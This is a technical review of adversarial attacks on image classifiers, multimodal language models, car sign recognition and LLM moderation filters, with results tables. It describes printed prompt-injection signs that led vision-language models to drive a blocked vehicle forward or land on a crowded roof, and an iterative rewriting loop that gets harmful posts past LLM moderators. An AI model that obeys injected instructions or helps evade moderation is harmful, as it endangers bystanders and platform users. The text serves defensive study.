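The loss $L$ measures the error of the classifier $f_\theta$ on the picture $x$, whose correct label is $y$. $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value in the picture, so the limit $\varepsilon$ applies to each value separately. The usual limits are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet (eight and four brightness steps).

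Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps where the fast gradient sign method takes one big one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe a version that starts from a random perturbation within the limit and then repeats

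$$\delta^{t}=\operatorname{proj}\left(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y)\right)\right)$$

The attacker moves every colour value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection, "proj", then pulls back any value that has gone past the limit.

Suppose the limit is 8, the step is 2, and the random start moves one colour value from its original 100 to 103. If the gradient is positive three times in a row, the value rises to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. The other values have also moved by then, so the gradient for this one may have changed sign. If so, the next step lowers the value to 106, a correction that a one-step attack can't make.

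PGD can also get stuck, so a failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful perturbation exists. Researchers therefore usually report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two refined versions of PGD and one method that uses no gradients. A picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for four defended networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. ResNet-101 got 46.5% right under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack, while Swin-L got 63.9% and 62.3%. Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower the score.

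### Attacks without the parameters

Computing the gradient requires the network's parameters. An attacker who sees only the scores for each category can estimate it instead, by nudging the picture a distance $h$ along some direction $u$ and back:

$$\nabla L\cdot u\approx\frac{L(x+hu)-L(x-hu)}{2h}$$

Each gradient estimate takes two queries. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 numbers, so estimating the gradient for each one separately would take 6,144 queries for a single PGD step, and an ImageNet picture would take about 301,000. Practical attacks estimate the gradient along a few random directions, or search at random without using gradients. Square Attack, a popular random search, adds coloured squares to the picture until the classifier errs.

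Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, cut the number of queries by doing most of the work on the attacker's own machine. Their attack trains a very small network on the target's past answers to predict how well a new perturbation would work, and uses that network many times between queries. They tested it on an undefended ResNet-18, using the 9,498 CIFAR-10 test pictures (94.98%) that the model classified correctly and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Their attack and Square Attack both succeeded on every picture, with medians of 50 and 67 queries respectively. They had tuned their own attack on this model but left Square Attack at its suggested settings, so the difference in queries is weaker evidence than the 100% success rate.

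Attacks on ImageNet classifiers take more queries. With a looser limit of 0.05, or about 13/255, and 1,000 pictures, Square Attack fooled the undefended Inception-v3 network 99.6% of the time, averaging 221 queries per success. An older random search called SimBA succeeded 84.8% of the time, with an average of 1,567 queries. These attacks all had access to the score for every category, which not every service returns.

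Recent work on transfer attacks, the other black-box route, has concentrated on commercial models that describe images.

### Training on attacked pictures

The main defence is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\right)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the problem an attacker tries to solve, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. For each batch of pictures, the developer runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. For the next batch, the developer runs PGD against the adjusted network, so the network can't simply memorise one set of perturbations.

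According to Bartoldson and colleagues, training against the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training. Robust networks also need far more data. The group's best model used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and 300 million synthetic pictures, compared with 50,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set.

Using a one-step attack during training would remove most of the extra computation per step, but the network sometimes learns to resist only that attack and loses nearly all its resistance to multi-step attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a strong one-step method failed this way in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs on a ResNet-18 avoided this failure and averaged 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under a second strong set of attacks, the safeguarded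 method scored within 0.1 points of multi-step training. The extra computation therefore looks reducible, at least for small networks.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered images has been harder to remove. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. At the standard limits on how much an image may be altered, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. About half of the comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, though every ImageNet match was exact. Only two of the robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by less than half a point. These results don't settle the theoretical question of whether robustness must reduce accuracy, but developers who use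 present methods should expect some loss.

### The best scores so far

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores defended classifiers with AutoAttack. In Bunzel's audit, the models from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) score highest on all three collections.

| Collection and limit | Robust accuracy | Same model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
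| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

These scores imply that the attack succeeds on about 20% of the CIFAR-10 images that the classifier otherwise gets right (18.3 of every 93.6). The rate is about 21% on ImageNet and 40% on CIFAR-100. An undefended network loses nearly all its correct answers under the same attack limits, so adversarial training clearly works. However, an attacker who can choose which picture to use can easily find one that the defended classifier gets wrong.

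Amini and colleagues modified the leading adversarially trained models without training a new network. They flattened small variations in the models' internal features because there was evidence that attacks rely on these variations more than correct answers do. This raised the record for accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. Bartoldson and colleagues had set the previous CIFAR-10 record of 73.71%, up from about 71% a year earlier.

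Bunzel found no RobustBench model newer than 2024, so the records may reflect a lack of new submissions as much as a limit on what is possible.

### How people do on the same pictures

People also mislabel some attacked pictures, so a model's score of 75% is closer to human accuracy than it may seem. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to label the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that their best model had misclassified. On average, the three labelled about 64% correctly. If people would also have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy over the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, against 73.71% for the model.

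Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid because they no longer matched their labels. In 39% of these, the attack had made the picture look like a different category, so most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. Without the invalid pictures, the model scores 79.49% and people 96.46%, a gap of about 17 points, which is about the same as with them included.

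The 90% figure for humans is rough. All three people were members of the research team, and the figure assumes they would make no mistakes on the remaining pictures, which overstates their accuracy. It also doesn't measure how well people resist attacks designed for humans, because this attack targeted the network.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power was used. Reaching human performance with the methods of 2024 would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. This estimate is a very long extrapolation, and better algorithms would change it, as they acknowledge. Still, it makes closing the gap through bigger training runs alone implausible.

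Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust ImageNet classifiers draw the lines between categories where people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and had 60 people choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures built around its own disagreements. The design nearly guarantees rates this close to 50%. Because the two classifiers disagree on every picture, exactly one of them matches each answer, and their average has to be 50%.

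The better evidence comes from 17 other RobustBench models that were not used to make the pictures. Their answers matched people's 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures are deliberately hard, so the gap is presumably smaller on ordinary photographs. Still, a classifier can give the same answer when a picture changes slightly and yet place the boundary between two categories where no person would.

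### What a fixed limit leaves out

Robust accuracy measures the worst error that a well-informed attacker can find within a given limit. This is useful to defenders because an attacker who knows less should do no better within the same limit. However, it doesn't measure how often real systems fail. Krone and colleagues call full access to the target model unrealistic, and in that respect the scores are too pessimistic.

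They are also too optimistic because an attacker can change pixels by more than eight steps of brightness (8/255). In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the robust accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network with ten-step adversarial training fell from 46.95% at 8/255 to 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, which is barely better than guessing among ten categories.

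Attackers can also make large changes to a few pixels instead of small changes to all of them. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) let the attacker recolour 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture freely. Under the strongest attacks, a ResNet-18 trained against small changes to every pixel kept only about 5% of its answers, while a similar network trained against changes to a few pixels kept about a third. Training against small changes to every pixel therefore gave little protection against large changes to a few, which are the kind a sticker makes.

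### Commercial models that describe images

Language models that accept pictures usually pass them first through an image encoder, which turns each picture into a list of features. Companies keep the encoders of their commercial models secret, but an attacker can perturb a photograph of one thing until several open encoders produce the features of another. The attack has transferred if a commercial model then describes the second thing.

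The largest recent test is by Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They crafted each picture against five open models ("surrogates"), solving

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\sum_{m=1}^{5}D_m\left(f_m(x+\delta),\,f_m(x_{\text{target}})\right)$$

where $f_m$ gives the features from surrogate $m$, and $D_m$ measures how far apart two sets of features are. The search is PGD again, with 300 steps and a limit of 16/255. That is twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit and four times the ImageNet one. Two additions did most to improve transfer. One matches parts of the picture as well as the whole, and the other varies brightness and colour during the search, so that the perturbation depends less on how any one encoder prepares its input.

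Jia and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 pairs of pictures, asking it to describe the crafted picture and the target picture in no more than 25 words. GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as success. The table gives their results for the new attack and for MPCAttack, from *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), which they ran with the same surrogates and limit.

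| Commercial model | MPCAttack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
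| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The attacker gets these rates on the first try, without having sent the target model any queries. Two unrelated photographs probably almost never get matching descriptions by accident, since one of the older attacks in the same comparison succeeded only 0.1% of the time on average across six of these models.

The results depend heavily on the threshold of 0.5, however. The judge's instructions reserve scores between 0.5 and 0.7 for descriptions of the same subject with different perspectives or missing details. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports that, at a threshold of 0.9, its own attack succeeded on 3.3% of 1,000 pairs for GPT-5.2, 3.8% for GPT-5.4 and 12.1% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack had similar success against versions that reason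 at length before answering, at 3.3% for GPT-5.4 and 15.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Results for FOA-Attack, an older method that both papers tested, show how much the success rate depends on the threshold. On GPT-5.4, it succeeded 29.6% of the time at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.6% of the time at 0.9. The average similarity score was almost identical in the two papers (0.296 and 0.300), so the attack was about equally strong in both. The first rate is relevant to an attacker who only needs the model to name the wrong subject, and the second to one who needs a close match to a particular picture. Getting the model to give any wrong description is easier than either. In one test on open models, MPCAttack did this 64.0% of the time, compared with 29.5% for a chosen target.

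Simple cleaning of the input helps only a little. Jia and colleagues tested six cleaning methods on 100 pairs per model, using an attack that was not adapted to them. The attack's average success rate across six commercial models was 85.5% without cleaning, 80.3% after JPEG compression and 58.7% after DISCO, a trained network that tries to remove perturbations. Without cleaning, the same attack on the same models succeeded on 75.0% of the full 1,000 pairs, so the smaller sample seems to have been easier to attack, and the drops in success are more informative than the rates themselves.

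Newer models resist attacks better in some product lines but not in others. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate fell by 8 points for the new attack and 14 for MPCAttack. Jia and colleagues had chosen their settings based on results from the six older models. That could explain part of the drop for the new attack but not the drop for MPCAttack, so the improvement is probably real. Claude Opus 5 was somewhat harder to fool than Opus 4.8, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to fool than 3.5 Flash. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 69.2% on Claude 4.6 to 76.5% on Claude 4.7. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), where models judged whether a crafted picture and text matched, small GPT-5 models resisted better than small GPT-4.1 models.

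Attacks have improved faster than the models. MPCAttack, from March 2026, fooled GPT-5.5 45.3% of the time. By August, a newer attack fooled GPT-5.6 Sol 61.4% of the time, even though that model is more resistant than GPT-5.5.

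## Trials with physical objects and commercial recognition products

Most of the image attacks covered so far gave the classifier a digital file exactly as the attacker made it. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign has much less control over the image the classifier receives. The printer shifts the colours, daylight changes the brightness, and a camera on an approaching car records the sign at a different size and angle in every frame. The attacker also can't alter the background behind the sign. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that physical attacks typically need much larger perturbations than digital ones, because a camera may not register a very small change.

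### Optimising over many views

Early printed attacks could fool a classifier through a phone camera held straight in front of the page, but often failed when the viewpoint changed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved much of this problem with a method called Expectation Over Transformation. The attacker searches for a perturbation that works on average over many simulated views:

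$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P\left(y^*\mid t(x')\right)-\lambda\,D\left(t(x'),t(x)\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the original picture or surface pattern, $x'$ is the altered one and $y^*$ is the wrong category the attacker wants. Each $t$ is a random change of view, such as a rotation, a shift in brightness or camera noise, and $T$ is the range of changes the attacker expects. $D$ measures how different the two versions look, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference. At each step, the attacker samples a new batch of views, averages the gradient over them and adjusts $x'$. For a solid object, $t$ includes rendering it from a random position. A wider range of views generally requires a more visible perturbation.

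Athalye and colleagues had full access to the classifier, Inception-v3. In simulation, the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen to 96.4% of random views of their altered pictures and 83.4% of random views of their altered 3D objects. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and gave it another wrong label in 16. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and gave it another wrong label in 31. Two objects are too few to show how much less often an attack succeeds in print than in simulation.

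### Stickers on stop signs

Road signs became the main test case because a car sees them in constantly changing conditions. An earlier attack had fooled face recognition systems with patterns printed on glasses frames, but the pose, distance and light varied little. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) optimised their perturbations using both real photographs of signs and simulated changes. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), confines the perturbations to the sign and penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

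A road sign classifier misread a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 combinations of distance and angle in the stationary test. It made the same error in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a car moving at up to 20 mph. It read the unaltered sign correctly every time. Stickers designed to look like written graffiti succeeded in 66.7% of the stationary photographs.

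These conditions favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had trained the classifier themselves, knew its parameters, and cropped each picture by hand around the sign. When they cropped less precisely, the attack's average success rate fell to 70%, or to 90% if any wrong answer counted as a success.

A car also needs a detector, which finds the sign in the whole scene before or while identifying it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) used data from the same research group to argue that the stickers did not fool the detectors of the time. The group soon extended RP2 to attack the YOLO detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed limit signs.

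*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test of RP2 stickers on a real speed limit sign, photographed from four distances, all under five metres. Four ordinary classifiers identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and defended versions did so in 12. The test used too few views of a single sign to show much about how the classifiers would perform in a car approaching at speed.

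### Hiding signs from cars on sale

The best test of sign attacks on cars that people can buy examined whether the attacks make a car miss a sign altogether, rather than misread it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. One recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both, so there were five functions to attack.

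For each type of sign, Wang and colleagues made six patterns by running three published attacks (a version of RP2 and two later methods, SIB and FTE) against two open detectors. This gave 30 combinations of pattern and function. They drove past each pattern three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The cars displayed the unaltered signs on every run.

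Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer between models. Both worked on all three runs, against the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both types. The other 28 failed on every run. FTE had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but fooled none of these four.

One reason for the low rate may be that the cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still acted on the hidden sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must work throughout the approach, because the car stores the sign if it recognizes it even for a moment. An attack that uses a fake sign only has to make the car recognize it once.

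Suppose an approach contains $m$ moments at which the car could store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability $x$, independently of the others. The formulas for repeated tries then give the chances of success over the whole approach:

$$P(\text{hide a real sign})=x^m,\qquad P(\text{show a fake sign})=1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x=0.5$ and $m=5$, these are about 3% and 97%. An average over video frames would report 50% for both.

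Wang and colleagues applied this calculation to their own physical tests on research models, but with separate rates for different distances. Even with full access to the target model, RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10.0% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres away. Its predicted success rate over a whole approach was 6.6%. The table compares the three attacks made without access to the target model. Its third and fourth columns cover only stop signs and show averages over six research models.

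| Attack | Transfer rate in original paper | Frames in which the repeat attack worked | Predicted success with sign memory | Successful combinations on cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 39.1% | 12.6% | 2 of 30 |

Part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% therefore appeared before any commercial car was tested. FTE transferred much worse in the repeat tests than in its original paper, although the reproduced attack matched the original when it had full access to its target (98.7% against 98.8%). Allowing for memory then cuts the average from 39.1% to 12.6%. On the cars, 2 of the 12 stop-sign combinations worked, or 16.7%, close to the predicted 12.6%. None of the 18 speed-limit combinations worked, and Wang and colleagues don't know why.

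Memory can't fully explain the results, because all six patterns failed against the car that recognised only stop signs, which did not remember them, and both successes were against a car that did. The scoring may account for some of this, if an attack counted as a failure when the car displayed the sign even briefly.

The low speed also made it harder to hide the sign. A car that can read a sign from 30 metres away has about 13 seconds to do so at 5 mph, but only about 2 seconds at 30 mph. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, independent of the others, it hides the sign for the whole approach about 25% of the time at 5 mph and 81% at 30 mph. Real frames are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the 6.67% could understate the risk on an ordinary road.

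### What three runs and four unnamed cars can establish

A pattern that works half the time would still fail three runs in a row one time in eight. However, none of the 30 combinations gave a mixed result, which suggests that most of the true rates were close to 0% or 100%. More runs would have helped, but testing one car already took over two hours. Wang and colleagues estimated that 30 runs per pattern would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change.

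Wang and colleagues disclosed only that the four cars they tested were among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Nobody outside the study can tell which one was vulnerable. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure looks more like a generous estimate than a minimum, because it counts every car sold by the five brands, including the one they didn't test, and assumes that each brand's other models behave like the one on the list.

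Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturers of all four cars. Software updates since then could have removed the weakness or introduced another, so the results apply only to the versions they tested. The temporary signs on the roof weren't on any map, so stored map data can't explain why the attacks failed. On a public road, a car that also used a map might resist attacks better, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the tested brands did this.

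### Making cars see signs that aren't there

Sign memory should help an attacker who plants a fake sign, since the system has to recognize it only once. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much more success with this kind of attack. The team, which included two researchers who had worked on the test of hiding attacks, used an image generator to make posters that look like street art or advertising but that an open detector identifies as road signs.

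In outdoor tests on that detector, the 60-centimetre posters worked in 83.3% of video frames. Posters that imitated a stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night. Those that imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign worked in more than 96% of frames in all conditions. Ma and colleagues then tested commercial cars from two unnamed brands, driving past each arrangement ten times on a sunny afternoon and clearing the system's memory between runs. The cars displayed the false speed limit or a false children-crossing warning on 97% of runs.

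The product rate therefore roughly matches the 97.7% rate for speed-limit posters on the research detector in sunshine. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since one counts frames and the other counts whole approaches, but there is no sign of the large drop seen with the hiding attacks. The attack may also depend less on one detector's quirks, because the image generator gives the poster large, natural-looking shapes. In digital tests, it worked 82.7% of the time on average across eight detectors, while SIB's fake stop sign worked 98.6% of the time on the detector it was built against and 17.0% on average.

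The 97% is how often a false sign appeared on the car's display, and the real cars did not have to brake. In a driving simulator, the fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. The posters also looked less ordinary than they might sound. Of 121 people who looked at the pictures, only 41% thought the poster was likely to appear in daily life, and 21% thought it showed a real sign, compared with 90% for an actual sign.

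### Written signs that machines obey

Some experimental robots and vehicles choose their next action using a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. An attacker can give such a model a false instruction by writing it on a sign, which is an indirect prompt injection delivered through a camera. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for wording and colours that would work across many pictures of a scene, so that the attacker needn't know exactly what the camera will see. The attack is black-box, but it assumes that the attacker knows the task and the developer's instructions to the model.

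Burbano and colleagues printed their signs and tested them on a small research vehicle with another robot blocking its path, so the correct decision was to stop. The table shows the share of cases in which the model's decision was to proceed.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the blocking robot | Sign beside the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

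In a related digital test, on street scenes not used in the search, the attack succeeded 81.9% of the time against GPT-4o and 51.3% against InternVL. The scenes and tasks differ, but printing the signs evidently didn't make the attack much weaker, probably because writing stays legible when the light or angle changes, whereas a pattern of coloured dots can lose its effect. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates on new pictures to its better text recognition, so improving a model's text recognition could make this attack easier. In one case, GPT-4o's output mentioned that the vehicle could collide with something but still instructed it to proceed because of the sign.

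Signs often need more than legible text to mislead a model. In a simulated emergency landing, GPT-4o chose to land on a crowded roof in 72.8% of pictures when Burbano and colleagues optimised both the words and the colours of the sign. The rate fell to 25.5% with well-chosen words in plain colours and to 6.3% with poorly chosen words in optimised colours. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80% in physical tests across the models it evaluated. The viewing angle made little difference, but signs farther away needed larger letters.

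These trials used research set-ups, so their rates don't carry over directly to a commercial robot with other sensors and safety checks. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested simple defences against 20 written attacks on robots that sort objects. Adding a defence to the model's instructions was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model, and a two-stage check was 85% to 100% effective. Masking all text before the picture reached the model was 100% effective, but it also stops a robot from reading legitimate signs. Burbano and colleagues point out that a self-driving car sometimes has to follow a sign held up by a road worker.

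## Experiments on text and image moderation filters

A social-media post reaches the filter exactly as its author wrote it, so the attacker doesn't have to account for how a camera or daylight might alter the input. But the post must also make sense to readers, because a disguised advertisement can't sell anything if nobody understands it. A test of a moderation filter therefore has to measure both whether the altered post gets through and whether people still understand it.

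### How platforms screen posts

Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so software checks each one first. The simplest check is a fixed rule, such as a list of banned words. Small trained classifiers are more flexible. Many build on BERT, a language model from 2018, and give each post a score for a quality such as toxicity. The platform then blocks posts that score above a threshold. Platforms have recently moved towards large language models, which can apply a policy written in plain language. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which software decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to human reviewers. An attacker who makes a harmful post look clearly harmless therefore avoids the reviewers too.

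The table lists the main classes of rewriting that people can follow but a filter may not.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Why a filter may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | Spelling, symbols or lookalike letters | The word no longer matches the banned list or the training examples |
| Sound and shape | Words swapped for others that sound alike, or written characters split into parts | The text contains different words from the ones a reader reconstructs |
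| Coded language | Slang or metaphor that a community shares | Each word is harmless in its ordinary sense |
| Implied hostility | Abuse recast as argument or insinuation | No forbidden expression appears |
| Layout and dilution | Harmful words spread through harmless text and made to stand out visually | The filter reads the words in order, without the visual cues |

Chinese gives attackers many ways to disguise words, because many characters share a pronunciation and many can be split into simpler ones. Implied hostility is hard to detect because people disagree about where argument ends and abuse begins. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, cite evidence that many systems that can detect explicit hate fail on hostile arguments that stay within a platform's rules.

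### Rewriting with feedback

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who revises posts after seeing a moderation filter's response, whereas most tests of these filters use a fixed set of posts. The team, based mainly at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, started with 5,002 real posts from Chinese shopping, social-media and local-service platforms. Every post had escaped a platform's moderation before a user reported it. Professional moderators recorded what each post meant and how its author had disguised it, and software grouped the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 with similar meanings and disguises.

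The simulated attacker looks for one rewriting strategy per cluster. In each round, a language model rewrites all the posts in the cluster according to the current strategy. The moderation model under test then passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a reason. An LLM judge compares the rewrite with the original and rates how well the harmful meaning survives. Finally, a language model studies the failures and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it raises the cluster's score:

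$$\mathrm{Score}(s;X)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}b_x\,c_x$$

Here $s$ is the strategy and $X$ is the cluster. $b_x$ is 1 if the rewritten post gets past the moderation model and 0 if not, and $c_x$ is the judge's rating from 0 to 1. A rewrite that gets through by losing its harmful meaning therefore scores zero. The published success rate counts rewrites that pass with a rating of at least 0.5. After 12 rounds, the method had roughly doubled the share of posts that leading models missed.

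| Moderation model | Original posts missed | Successful rewrites after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The models rank in almost the same order in both columns, so a one-shot test with real evasive posts was a fair guide to which moderator was better. It was a poor guide to how often any of them would fail against a persistent attacker. Most of the rise in failures came in the early rounds, so a platform that hoped to stop such an attacker by limiting repeated submissions would have to apply the limit after only a few attempts.

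The attack's average success rate across the seven models also varied by type of content: 91.7% for pornographic posts, 89.8% for gambling and fraud, 82.2% for advertising that directs people off the platform, 78.0% for spam and 62.5% for abuse. The range was wider for GPT-5.5, from 46.8% for abuse to 97.7% for gambling and fraud. Abuse may be harder to disguise because an insult has to remain insulting, while an advertiser mainly needs to convey a name or a number. In one cluster of posts promoting gambling sites, the models caught every original post but missed an average of 85.7% of the rewrites.

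Training on past violations did little to stop the attacks. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on 5,000 posts from a working moderation system, half of them harmful. The attack success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% on one model, but rose from 91.2% to 91.4% on another and from 90.6% to 92.5% on the third. A model trained on past violations learns from disguises people have already used, but the attacker searches for new ones. The training set was small, and a platform that kept retraining on new evasions might do better.

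### How far the 80% carries over to a real platform

All 5,002 posts had already evaded one filter, so the 38.4% miss rate is much higher than a model would show on ordinary harmful posts. Encouragingly, the leading models still caught more than three in five of these posts, which the platforms' own moderation had missed. The test included no harmless posts, so it can't show how many of those the models would also have blocked.

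The experiments targeted language models given a written instruction, not complete moderation systems. A platform can also check an account's history, limit how often it posts and send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. Users can report posts too, and their reports exposed every post in the collection, but only after people had seen it.

The instructions also told the models to let a post through when the evidence was insufficient. Jian and colleagues argue that this leniency can't explain the rise by itself, because the models had the same instructions before and after the rewriting. This argument is incomplete, because the leniency helps an attacker most when the rewriting makes a post less clear. A stricter instruction might therefore have reduced the rise as well as the starting level.

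The simulated attacker also had unusually good feedback. It received the moderator's reason for each decision, while an ordinary user might learn only that a post had disappeared. It made many submissions, some 260 over 12 rounds for an average cluster of about 22 posts. The strategies might do worse on new posts of the same kind, because the same posts served both to choose the strategy and to measure its success.

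An attacker could avoid most of these submissions by developing the rewrites against another model. Jian and colleagues took finished rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro and tested them on the other two models, where 48.7% to 55.4% succeeded. These rates are 14 to 21 percentage points above the miss rates for the original posts. When the attacker had feedback from the target itself, the gain was 36 to 41 points, so roughly half of it carries over to a different target.

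The attack's success depends heavily on which model the attacker uses. The main test used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for rewriting, judging and revising the strategy, partly because it seldom refuses such work. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the target, the attack succeeded 73.0% of the time with DeepSeek, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 refused, gave a warning or wrote something acceptable in 79.5% of cases. Gemini missed 37.1% of the original posts, so an attacker using Qwen3-32B would have gained only 2.8 percentage points from 12 rounds of rewriting, and one using GPT-5.5 would have succeeded less often than by posting the originals unchanged. Each comparison changed the judge as well as the rewriter, so some of the difference may come from stricter ratings.

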